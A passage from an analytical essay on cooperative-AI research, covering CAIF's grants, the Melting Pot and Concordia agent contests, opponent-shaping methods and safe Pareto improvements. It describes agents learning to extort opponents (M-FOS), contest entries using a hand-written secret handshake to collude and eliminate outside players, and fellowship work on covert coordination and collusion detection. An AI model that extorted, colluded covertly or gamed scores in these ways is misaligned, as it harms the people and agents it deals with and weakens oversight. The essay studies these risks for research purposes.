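| Cooperation and negotiation in language models | Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Partly relevant |
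| A laboratory for multi-agent learning | Oxford | $216,000 | Partly relevant |
| Negotiation in humanitarian crises | Harvard | $214,000 | Partly relevant |
| Leaders who commit to a strategy | Harvard | $140,000 | Partly relevant |
| A contest between learning agents | MIT | $134,000 | Partly relevant |
| Defining and signalling intentions | Cornell | $124,000 | Partly relevant |
| Steering how other agents learn | University College London | $13,000 | Partly relevant |
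| How people judge helping and hindering | Stanford | $500,000 | General |
| Measuring how cooperative agents are | Michigan | $347,000 | General |
| Norms for sharing resources | Washington | $294,000 | General |
| Combining many people's preferences | Harvard | $233,000 | General |
| When learning agents cooperate unprompted | Bonn | $189,000 | General |
| Adapting quickly to new teammates | New York University | $151,000 | General |

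Hatz's project is the one most clearly about conflict. SIPRI's short study is meant to alert diplomats to what might go wrong between AI agents and to prepare for a larger project on how governments could respond. The CLR grant's connection to conflict is less obvious, but Clifton had listed a wish to do harm among the causes of conflict, and a spiteful agent might carry out a threat that a merely selfish one would abandon.

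Among the partly relevant grants, the one to Washington and Berkeley pays for a test of how language models negotiate, deceive and reason about other agents in conversation with people. Its summary mentions defending against models capable of coercion, but the main subject is negotiation. Harvard's humanitarian project uses AI to advise people in multiparty talks and will try the method with frontline negotiators. It might teach researchers something about bargaining, although the bargaining is between humans.

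The largest grant for general cooperation, $500,000 to Stanford, pays for computer models of how people decide whether one agent helped or hindered another. Ariel Procaccia's project at Harvard is also general, but it comes close to the original problem. It studies how one AI system should act for a group of people who want different things, and one of its two methods maximises the product of their utilities, much as the Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the parties' gains. Because the project involves only one system, the question of what happens when two systems insist on different rules doesn't arise.

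Several of these decisions could reasonably go the other way:

| How the grants are sorted | Conflict | Partly relevant | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the rule above | 3 grants, $0.20m (6%) | 7 grants, $1.29m (40%) | 6 grants, $1.71m (54%) |
| Generously | 6 grants, $0.92m (29%) | 4 grants, $0.57m (18%) | 6 grants, $1.71m (54%) |
| Strictly | 1 grant, $0.06m (2%) | 6 grants, $1.07m (33%) | 9 grants, $2.07m (65%) |

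In the generous version, the project on negotiating language models counts as research on conflict because it refers to coercion. Harvard's work on commitment and MIT's contest, which included scenarios about bargaining and enforcement, also count. In the strict version, only Hatz's project counts as research on conflict. CLR's is classed as a study of how training shapes goals, SIPRI's as mainly a way to raise awareness, and the grants to Oxford, Cornell and University College London as general research on learning and intention.

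So between 2% and 29% of the money went to conflict, and about 6% seems the most natural reading. More than half went to general cooperation in every version. This supports the view that the foundation's typical project was far from the 2019 concern, but the middle group is large, so much of the rest could still be useful to someone working on that concern.

All three grants on conflict began in 2025. The 13 other projects on the two lists began earlier, and none had conflict at its centre. Clifton's arrival can hardly explain the change, since CAIF published all three grants less than seven weeks later and the deadline for that year's research grants had been in January. The three grants were also small, averaging about $66,000 compared with $231,000 for the others.

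CAIF made four more grants in 2025 that it had not described by July. If all four dealt with conflict and were of average size, the share would rise from 6% to about 25%.

### Did the general projects crowd out research on threats?

A low share would be more worrying if CAIF had turned away good proposals on conflict to pay for others, but its accounts suggest it had enough money to fund more. At the end of 2023, CAIF expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024 if it received enough good proposals. It received a little more than 350 applications and funded three, for a total of £657,000, with two others under revision. It finished 2024 with £2.7 million in reserve, although its policy called for only about £150,000.

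The payments in the accounts make it fairly clear that the three successful projects were Michigan's on measuring cooperativeness, Washington's on norms about shared resources, and Harvard's on humanitarian negotiation. None is mainly about conflict between AI systems. But CAIF could have afforded to fund a strong proposal on commitment races as well as these three.

This is evidence against the simplest form of displacement, in which milder projects use up a fixed budget. It doesn't explain why so few grants dealt with threats. Perhaps hardly anyone applied to study them, which would fit the shortage of experts that Clifton described in 2021. Or applicants may have guessed from the foundation's name and past grants that it wanted something else. Reviewers used to social dilemmas may also have found proposals about threats harder to judge. The subjects of the rejected applications would help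 to distinguish these explanations, but CAIF hasn't published them. It responded to the low success rate by making the scope of its calls more specific for 2025, and the grants on conflict appeared that year.

### The laboratory with two funders

CAIF's first major grant, of $500,000, went to FOCAL, a new laboratory led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. CAIF described the goal in its *Announcements* as creating foundations of game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents. In September 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which funded CAIF, committed another $3 million directly to the laboratory. It may have done so directly because CAIF had existed as a company for less than three months and was not yet ready to take applications.

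The laboratory is hard to classify. According to CAIF's summary, it is meant to build an understanding of how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems", and no other entry on either list includes the word "catastrophic". Conflict is central by that description, but basic research on games and decisions is also general theory, which is only partly relevant under the rule above.

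The choice matters more than all the borderline cases put together, because the $3.5 million for FOCAL is larger than the other 16 grants combined:

| What the count includes | Share for conflict if FOCAL counts as conflict | Share if FOCAL is partly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 other grants | 6% | 6% |
| Those and CAIF's $500,000 for FOCAL | 19% | 5% |
| Those and the funder's $3 million as well | 55% | 3% |

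A reader could therefore conclude that almost none of the new money went to catastrophic conflict by looking only at CAIF's grants, or that more than half did by following the funder. The laboratory's actual research, including its work on safe Pareto improvements, is a better guide than the wording of a grant summary.

Macroscopic Ventures has also supported CLR directly, so it may be paying CLR to study threats and CAIF to build a wide field. If so, a low share of conflict research at CAIF would be partly planned, and wouldn't show that the funder had lost interest. Macroscopic Ventures gave away around $30 million in 2025, far more than the £1.7 million that CAIF spent on everything in 2024, but the $30 million also covers other causes, and without a breakdown we can't tell how much went to preventing conflict.

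The grant lists leave out much of CAIF's own activity. In 2024 it spent £278,000 on fellowships for doctoral students, slightly more than its largest research grant that year. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) includes one fellow who is studying how agents coordinate covertly and another who is building tools to detect collusion, both of whom would count as partly relevant. CAIF also spent £382,000 on staff and £250,000 on events in 2024. Its staff worked on the report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues that year, and persuaded the drafters to include some of those risks in the European Union's code of practice for AI. A joint fund that CAIF and several partners announced in June 2026 is worth $10 million, about three times the total of the 16 grants.

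## 2021 to 2024: what the multi-agent benchmarks measured

In 2023 and 2024 CAIF co-sponsored two contests to test how well AI agents cooperate with strangers. A contest can influence a field more than a grant of the same size, because everyone who wants to show progress has to work on whatever it scores. The first contest used Melting Pot, a collection of small video games that DeepMind released in 2021. Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, who helped create Melting Pot, had also co-written "Open Problems in Cooperative AI".

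### How Melting Pot scores agents

Agents that train together can learn to predict each other so well that they seem to cooperate, and then fail when they meet other agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for this. Agents may practise without limit on a "substrate", the physical part of a game, meaning its map, objects and rules. They are then tested as "focal" players in a "scenario", which combines the substrate with "background" players they have never met.

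The designers train each background player to behave in a particular way, such as helping only when others help. In some scenarios the focal players are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar background players, while in others they are the minority and have to fit in. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic. The test is fairly close to the one kind of MARL research that Critch exempted from his low score, namely work on separately trained agents whose tasks set them against each other.

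The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, most of them with mixed motives.

An agent's main score is the average reward of the focal players, which leaves out whatever the background players get. Some games hand out far more points than others, so the researchers rescale the rewards:

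score = (focal players' reward − low mark) / (high mark − low mark)

The low mark usually comes from agents that act at random, and the high mark from "exploiters", agents trained directly on the test scenario. If random agents earn 10 points and exploiters earn 110, focal players that earn 60 score 0.5.

Scaling scores so that random agents get 0 and the best agents get 1 can be badly misleading. In a game called Coins, random agents do so much damage that any other agent looks good by comparison. In a hypothetical case where random agents earn −300, the best agents earn 100, and agents that never cooperate earn 0, the uncooperative agents would score 0.75. Agapiou and colleagues found that every algorithm they tested appeared to do well at Coins, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, random agents beat all the trained ones because they kept out of the way of the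 competent background players.

### Clean Up

Clean Up is a seven-player game with an orchard and a river that slowly fills with pollution. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and they stop growing beyond a certain level of pollution. A player earns one point for each apple it eats and nothing for cleaning.

Each player sees a small square of the map as a coloured image, covering nine rows in front of it, one behind, and five columns to either side. It can move, turn, clean the patch of river just ahead, or fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps. It must learn the rules by trial and error. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, while the others keep eating there.

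Suppose a spell of cleaning makes 14 more apples grow, all seven players share them equally, and the cleaner could have picked five apples in the same time. The cleaner gets two apples but gives up five, while the other six players gain 12 between them, so each player would rather someone else did the cleaning.

In the 2021 tests, self-interested agents did no better at Clean Up than agents that acted at random. Leibo and colleagues also trained "prosocial" agents, which received the group's average reward instead of their own, and only these learned to do better than random. But prosocial agents did worse than self-interested ones across the whole suite. In Bach or Stravinsky and the Stag Hunt, they did well among themselves but poorly with strangers, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them.

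A high score at Clean Up doesn't always come from cleaning. Four of the scenarios in Melting Pot 2.0 reward quite different behaviour:

| Background players | How the focal players score well |
|---|---|
| Four altruists who clean and rarely eat | Eat, and never clean |
| Three free riders who never clean | Clean together, then hurry back to eat |
| Four who switch between cleaning and eating every 200 steps | Clean while the others eat |
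| Five who clean once enough others are cleaning | Clean at the start, then leave it to them |

Agapiou and colleagues reasonably defend the altruist scenario on the grounds that someone should eat the apples and the altruists won't. Still, an agent that does well in all four scenarios has mainly shown that it can work out what kind of agents it is playing with, which is a useful skill but one that deceptive agents can also have.

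### The 2023 contest

The 2023 contest aimed, among other things, to advance cooperative AI and reach some agreement on how to measure cooperation, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page. It offered $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 in computing time. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that it attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. The organisers chose four games: Clean Up, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a berry-growing game called Allelopathic Harvest, and Territory: Rooms, in which players claim walls and can eliminate one another.

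Twenty-three teams reached the final, which used 51 scenarios that the organisers had kept secret. Here a score of 1 meant matching the best earlier algorithm, and eight teams scored higher. This is progress, but it is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because the secret scenarios resembled the public ones, and during a ten-day practice phase teams could adjust their agents after seeing their scores on 12 of the 51. The two best teams also did very well in a few games and badly in others.

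The winning agents followed rules that a team had written by hand for each game, instead of learned policies. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes their strategy for Territory: Rooms. Each agent begins with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treats any neighbour that doesn't perform the same sequence as a background player. The agents later break through walls to take the background players' territory, and attack those players when they can.

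This is a crude version of Tennenholtz's program, which recognises copies of itself. Agents in the contest couldn't read each other's code or send messages, so the winners improvised a secret handshake. The agents that won this contest in cooperation worked with each other and shut everyone else out, as Critch had feared machines would learn to do. But people wrote the handshake, so it isn't evidence that agents would invent one themselves. Trivedi and colleagues found that hand-written agents harmed the background players more than trained agents did.

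The organisers chose scenarios in which an agent could serve both its own goals and the general welfare, but an agent could still score well by serving only its own goals. Videos show two focal agents eliminating the only background player and then peacefully sharing its territory. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background players badly off, and concluded that a future contest should use several measures of welfare.

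### Concordia

The next contest, in 2024, had many of the same organisers but used stories instead of video games. In Concordia, language models play characters who talk, bargain and act, while another model, the game master, decides what happens. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page lists the main goal as building a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models, with designing cooperative agents second.

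Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five settings:

| Setting | What the characters do |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt |
| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub with friends who have different favourites |
| Haggling | Negotiate the price of fruit |
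| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to join a strike for higher wages |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages that raiders threaten |

Every team had to use the same model, the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The teams designed the code around it, which could, for instance, give an agent a memory or do its arithmetic. There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents, which the organisers tested in 14 new scenarios.

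The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than in the final test. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have become too specialised, in which case the low average is partly due to how the teams prepared.

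These results replaced those from Melting Pot as the field's evidence of how well agents cooperate, but they also dated quickly. Gemma 2 was small even when the organisers chose it, partly for its low cost, and it sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer. Much more capable models have since come out, so 0.426 reflects what people could do with one cheap model in 2024 and is a poor guide to agents in 2026. The finding about over-specialised agents may last longer, because it has now appeared in both contests.

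### Agents that shape each other's learning

A separate line of research, on "opponent shaping", came closer to commitment races and began before both the 2019 warnings and the new field. In opponent shaping, a learning agent accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the first such method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They warned that artificial agents that fail to learn reciprocity could cause disastrous outcomes.

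Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine how two agents behave, and V₁ and V₂ the rewards they can expect. An ordinary learner treats the other agent as fixed and changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises its own reward:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁

Here δ is the size of the step. A LOLA agent expects the other agent to take a learning step too, of size η, and adds a second term:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

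The second term is how much the first agent gains when the second changes its behaviour, multiplied by how much the first agent's behaviour alters the direction in which the second learns. If I want you to cooperate, and you gain more from cooperating when I reward it, this term pushes me to reward it.

LOLA worked in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version studied, both players get −1 a round if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Ordinary learners ended up defecting and got about −2 each per round. Two LOLA agents cooperated because they learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Foerster and colleagues also found that an agent gained nothing by looking one step further ahead to exploit LOLA, which suggested that the method was safe to use.

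That reassurance failed five years later, when *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that treats a whole game as a single move in a longer one. After each game, M-FOS chooses how to play the next, and it learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward over 100 games while its opponent keeps learning. It does not need to be told how its opponent learns, as LOLA does, and it can plan much further ahead than LOLA's single step.

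M-FOS learned to extort an ordinary learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It averaged −0.51 while its opponent averaged −2.14, less than the opponent would have got if both had always defected. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the opponent was cooperating, then alternated between extorting it and defecting outright. M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. However, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better result. With the other training method, it only drew with LOLA.

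Against an opponent that always found its best reply, M-FOS came close to the extortion strategy that Press and Dyson discovered mathematically in 2012. An extortioner fixes the ratio between the two players' gains over mutual defection, for example by ensuring that its own gain is twice its victim's. A victim who cooperates fully then gets −1.4 and the extortioner gets −0.8. Refusing would leave the victim with −2, so its best reply is to cooperate. Such a victim is the consequentialist "coward" of Kokotajlo's post, and M-FOS learned to extort it without anyone having programmed a threat.

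When two M-FOS agents trained together, they cooperated, scoring −1.01 each. This required a schedule in which each agent first trained against ordinary learners and gradually moved to playing another M-FOS agent. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) again reports extortion-like behaviour, in longer and more complex games, so that behaviour wasn't peculiar to one method. Researchers have kept refining these methods, as in *LOQA* (2024).

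### Two LOLA agents play Chicken

Lu and colleagues also tried Chicken, with 0 for each driver if both swerve, 1 and −1 if only one does, and −100 each for a crash:

| Pairing | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| LOLA and M-FOS | 0.87 | −0.94 |
| LOLA and M-FOS, if M-FOS can choose how it starts | −1.5 | 0.5 |
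| Two LOLA agents | −85.96 | −85.96 |

After a single learning step in the game of Chicken, a LOLA agent usually goes straight so that the other driver will learn to swerve, and most opponents do. When two LOLA agents play each other, both use this strategy, and they crash most of the time.

The update rule explains why. In a single round with the milder Chicken payoffs used earlier, where a crash gives both drivers 0, let q₁ and q₂ be the drivers' chances of going straight. The ordinary part of the first driver's update is 0.5 − q₂, which moves it toward swerving if the other will probably go straight. LOLA's extra term is η(0.5 + q₁), which is always positive and so always moves the driver toward going straight. When a crash is certain, the ordinary part is −0.5 and the extra term is 1.5η, so neither driver backs down if η is more than a third.

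A worse crash makes LOLA less careful, whereas it made the drivers in the earlier examples of deterrence more careful. If the crash gives each driver −9 instead of 0 and η is 0.5, the pull towards swerving grows from 0.5 to 9.5, but the pull towards going straight grows from 0.75 to 52.5. This is because LOLA predicts that the other driver will give way faster when it has more to lose. The experiment used a repeated game and is more complicated than this, but the same effect probably explains the −85.96.

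The two results for LOLA against M-FOS show the advantage of committing first. If M-FOS starts at random, LOLA makes its threat early and M-FOS yields. If M-FOS can choose its opening behaviour, LOLA gets the worse outcome. Kokotajlo had predicted this pattern for systems much more capable than these narrow programs.

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to agents that press ahead expecting the other to respond, behaviour that *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant". Both papers treat this as a mathematical flaw and offer a better algorithm. Making the algorithm consistent or more sophisticated would not settle who should yield in Chicken, although M-FOS did learn to avoid the crash when it played against itself.

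CAIF sponsored one of the M-FOS paper's four authors. That makes the paper an awkward case for the policy on differential progress, because it showed how a learned threat can end in disaster and also introduced a better way to exploit other agents. Lu and colleagues present the exploitation mainly as an achievement. They suggest that M-FOS could in future shape trading models and recommendation systems, and they don't discuss the dangers.

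### How close the games came to the 2019 concern

The table below compares five parts of the 2019 concern with the two benchmarks and with the small games used for opponent shaping. "Partial" means that a game contains something similar but leaves out what made it dangerous:

| Part of the concern | Melting Pot | Concordia contest | Opponent-shaping games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible commitments | Partial: players can destroy territory for good, but can't bind their own future choices | Absent: characters can make promises, and can break them | Partial: LOLA goes straight as if bound, but could still learn to swerve |
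| Credible threats | Partial: some background players punish a defection forever, but can't warn anyone | Partial: workers can strike against a boss | Present: agents learn to extort |
| Rival ideas of fairness | Partial: groups want different berries, but have no views on fairness | Partial: merchants want different prices | Partial: each driver wants the other to yield |
| Agents that can inspect one another | Absent: agents see only the map around them | Absent: characters know each other only by what they say and do | Present: the basic form of LOLA uses the other agent's parameters |
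| Catastrophic losses | Partial: a player can be out for the rest of a game, but the score is an average | Partial: raiders may attack, but a disaster is just one low score | Present: a crash costs 100 times as much as yielding |

Melting Pot's version of Chicken came nearest to a commitment race. Players collect objects that stand for "swerve" or "straight", and when two players meet, the objects they carry determine how they play. A player with three "straight" objects and one "swerve" object goes straight with weight 0.75. Collecting objects is therefore a way to commit. Players can't see what others are carrying, but an attentive player could watch what a rival picks up, so the game could have supported a study of visible and hidden commitments.

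The background players that never forgave a defection followed the grim strategy that Clifton had called extremely dangerous. In the contest's Prisoner's Dilemma, some retaliated after one defection and others after two or three. Players couldn't send messages, so a focal agent learned of the threat only by provoking retaliation. This tests whether an agent behaves well when it might meet a vengeful player, but not how it responds to an ultimatum or whether it would issue one.

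Allelopathic Harvest contains a true bargaining problem. Sixteen players all do better if most of the berries are the same colour, but half of them prefer red and the other half green. In one scenario, four players who like red join twelve who plant green, and their best option is to give in. But an agent that always gives in to the majority will also give in to a bully, and the score doesn't distinguish that agent from one that gives in only when it is sensible.

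Averaging is a particular problem for catastrophic losses because it can hide them when they are rare. The 2023 final ran each scenario 80 times. An agent that scored 1 in 79 games and 0 in one ruinous fight would average 0.9875 and probably win, even though that fight matters more than the other 79 games to someone worried about catastrophe.

A deeper reason why bargaining fits badly into a benchmark is that designers must decide in advance what counts as cooperation before they can score it. Smith and colleagues sorted strategies into cooperative and uncooperative ones beforehand, which they say let them avoid the old problem of comparing one person's welfare with another's. Trivedi and colleagues added up everyone's rewards, for simplicity. In both cases, the designers decided the question that the parties to a bargaining problem disagree about. A designer could instead score how often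 agents fail to reach any agreement, which doesn't require deciding which agreement is fair.

### What the games were good for

The people who built these games were trying to fix a different problem. In 2017 Foerster and colleagues complained that most deep MARL research dealt with agents that shared a goal or with pure conflict, where progress is easier to measure. Melting Pot gave researchers dozens of games between those extremes and a common scoring method. These games countered the focus on pure conflict that Dafoe and colleagues had criticised.

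Small games also make it easier to see why agents fail. The crash between two LOLA agents is easy to explain because the game has four outcomes and the update rule fits on one line. If the same two agents had failed in one of Concordia's villages, it would have been hard to tell a commitment problem from a misunderstanding or a badly worded prompt. This is a better argument for tiny games like Chicken than for Melting Pot, whose agents have to learn to see and move before they can cooperate.

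Melting Pot was also open to extension, so anyone could have added background players that issue ultimatums, or a substrate in which agents publish binding promises. The gaps in the table therefore reflect what people chose to build rather than the limits of the tools.

*CoDreamer* (2024) used Melting Pot games but gave all the agents a single shared reward and left out the unfamiliar players. This turned them into games of pure common interest, which suited a study of communication but removed what made Melting Pot relevant to conflict. One paper can't establish how common this was, but a count of papers using a mixed-motive benchmark could overstate how many studied mixed motives.

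### Cooperation or general skill?

An agent can do well in these games because it cooperates, or because it navigates well, collects apples quickly and dodges attacks. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate cooperation from these other skills in *Beyond the high score*, using data from the 2023 contest.

The organisers had labelled each of the 51 final scenarios with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels. For each entry, they estimated the chance that it had each ability, together with a "base chance", which measures how well it did where an ability wasn't needed. They predicted the entry's score on a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each ability. Each number is the entry's estimated chance of having the ability if the scenario requires it, and its base chance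 if not.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scenario requires only reciprocity. One entry has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.5, so its predicted score is 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.37. Another has a base chance of 0.85 and a reciprocity of 0.9, so its predicted score is 0.85⁶ × 0.9, or about 0.34. The less cooperative entry has the higher predicted score, even though the scenario requires cooperation.

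The real entries showed a similar pattern. The highest-scoring ones had clearly higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Some abilities were associated with higher scores, but Tešić and colleagues think the leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation.

The study has some weaknesses. Some abilities were needed in only a few scenarios, and several labels always appeared together, so the method couldn't tell them apart. Tešić and colleagues also kept only the labels that went with lower scores, and drew profiles only for entries whose results the model predicted reasonably well. The result still agrees with what the organisers saw in the videos, and with the winners having written their agents by hand. A higher rank in 2023 was probably not good evidence of a more cooperative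 agent.

The evidence for Concordia is more favourable but weaker. Its organisers tried to choose scenarios in which an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains, and scores were lower in scenarios labelled as requiring social abilities. A language model that rated the agents' conversations for traits such as fairness and empathy tended to give higher ratings to the agents that scored well. But persuasion was the ability that best separated the top entries from the baseline. Rewarding persuasion is questionable by CAIF's own standard, because an agent that can persuade its neighbours to form an alliance may be equally able to persuade them to accept a bad bargain.

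In 2021 Leibo and colleagues suggested a partial remedy, which was to also measure how the background players fare, as a sign of how agents might affect people. The 2023 organisers looked at this figure in their analysis but didn't use it to rank the teams.

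## 2021 to 2026: research on preventing AI conflict after the new field began

The people who built Melting Pot and Concordia had to decide in advance what counted as cooperation. In November 2021 six researchers published experiments in which the agents disagreed about what counted. Three of the researchers worked at CLR, a fourth had been an intern there, a fifth had CLR's financial support, and the sixth was Allan Dafoe, by then at DeepMind.

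### Fair agents that cannot agree

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study a harder version of Bach or Stravinsky. In the usual game the friends can toss a coin, which gives both the same average payoff and wastes nothing. Here the two concerts are no longer mirror images of each other:

| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
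|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The Bach concert gives one player 4 and the other 1, while the Stravinsky concert gives each player 2. Bach has the larger total, 5 against 4, but Stravinsky is better for whoever does worse. The Nash rule multiplies the two payoffs, which gives 4 for either concert. It favours a coin toss between them, because the average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5. A reasonable person could defend any of these three standards. If two companies train their agents on different standards, the agents may fail to agree even though each is trying to be fair. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

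They compared four games. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a grid game called the Coin Game, each have one obvious cooperative outcome. The other two were the repeated version of the game above and a new Coin Game with two kinds of coin. Players must step onto a "cooperation" coin together to collect it, while a "disagreement" coin goes to the player of the same colour. Always collecting cooperation coins gives the highest total but favours one player, so a player who cares about equality would sometimes let the other take a disagreement coin without retaliating.

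Some agents used LOLA. Others used a form of tit-for-tat that learns two plans, one that maximises a chosen standard of fairness and one that punishes defectors. A pair of agents got the top score if its result was the best possible by any of the standards in the experiment, so the researchers didn't have to choose one standard.

The results followed the pattern that Clifton's overview had described for LOLA. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the games with one obvious cooperative outcome. In the other two games, they did slightly worse if they shared a standard and much worse if they didn't. In the new Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agent mistook fair play by another standard for cheating and punished it. Kokotajlo had imagined a similar failure on a larger scale, in which two AGIs went to war over rival definitions of bullying.

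As a partial remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave the agent a list of acceptable standards. Before punishing the other player, the agent checks whether that player is simply following a different standard, and if so it picks again from its list. These agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts two standards ends up following whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on, so the method reduces conflict only if at least one side is willing to be exploited. Each side therefore gains from keeping its list short, and two short lists may not overlap.

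The agents also knew each other's rewards exactly, which real negotiators rarely do, and people wrote the agents' lists. The experiments show that the failure occurs in simple learners, but they provide little evidence about how common it would be among much more capable ones.

### CLR's 2022 argument

Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni took up that larger question in a 2022 series of posts for CLR. They asked when very capable AI systems would fight, and when technical work done in advance could make a difference. They distinguished conflict that is bad by the systems' own goals from conflict that is terrible for people but not bad by those goals.

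The usual causes of war are private information and an inability to commit. Advanced AI systems might overcome both if they can prove what they know and bind themselves to a deal. But a system may withhold information that would weaken its position if revealed. Even systems with both abilities can miscoordinate, with each committing to a demand based on a wrong guess about what the other will accept. As Kokotajlo had feared, a system may also make such a commitment before it can see the danger.

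The other kind of conflict comes from the systems' goals. A spiteful system, or one that values punishment for its own sake, would not regard a fight as a failure and would have no interest in better bargaining methods. The Center on Long-Term Risk had made the related point in 2021 that agents strongly motivated to find agreements might work out good methods without help, while misaligned agents might ignore any method they were given.

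Alignment helps with both kinds of conflict, since people could tell an obedient system not to fight. It helps less if the system has no time to consult anyone, or if the people it consults don't understand the problem either. The argument is a list of ways conflict could happen, with no estimate of how likely each is. But it shaped CLR's later work, which had one programme on bargaining methods and another on malicious motives.

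### Safe Pareto improvements

The flexible agents of 2021 avoided conflict by making concessions. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, computer scientists then at Duke University, looked for changes that required none. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) does this no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so nobody has to predict who would have won.

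Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want a desert that turns out to contain oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can do either with an army or without one. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both commissions will raise one and face these payoffs:

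| With armies | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | -3, -3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments could instead tell their commissions to raise no army, and to treat the outcome where both demand the desert as if it were worth −3 to each country. The commissions then face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, no war follows, and each country actually gets 1. Each parliament's instruction has to depend on the other giving the same one, because an unarmed country that meets an army gets −5.

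In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out in 1 case in 16, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. Under the new instructions it is 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds, because at worst the change makes no difference.

Formally, let G be the original game and G′ the game that the players tell their representatives to play, which may have fewer options and different payoffs. G′ is an SPI on G if every player is certain to do at least as well, by their own payoffs, when the representatives play G′ as when they play G.

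To prove that anything satisfies this definition, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. They also assume that representatives treat two games alike if they differ only in the labels of their options and the scale of their payoffs. This last assumption could fail for people, who may be drawn to an option by its name.

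The main results concern what SPIs can achieve and how hard they are to find:

- A change is an SPI exactly when one can match every outcome the representatives might have reached with outcomes at least as good for everybody.
- If the players submit programs that can read each other, they can make any SPI stable, so that neither gains by backing out. This requires that each player would by default have got at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone.
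- Deciding whether a game has an SPI is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as games grow. It becomes fast if the representatives can choose among newly made options that stand for any mixture of the original outcomes.

The safety requirement also rules out some attractive agreements. In one game that resembles Chicken, the players could agree on an outcome worth 3 to each. If they would otherwise have reached (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, each would expect only 2. But the agreement isn't an SPI, because whoever would have got 4 loses by it. An SPI can still reduce the harm when the two drivers would have crashed.

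Oesterheld began this research at CLR's predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute, and the US National Science Foundation supported the paper. A short version came out in 2021 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. Oesterheld and Conitzer published the full version in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in October 2022.

### Surrogate goals and simulated wars

Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed the idea of surrogate goals at CLR before the general theory existed. It requires only one side to change. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run part of his business. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, both she and Bob lose.

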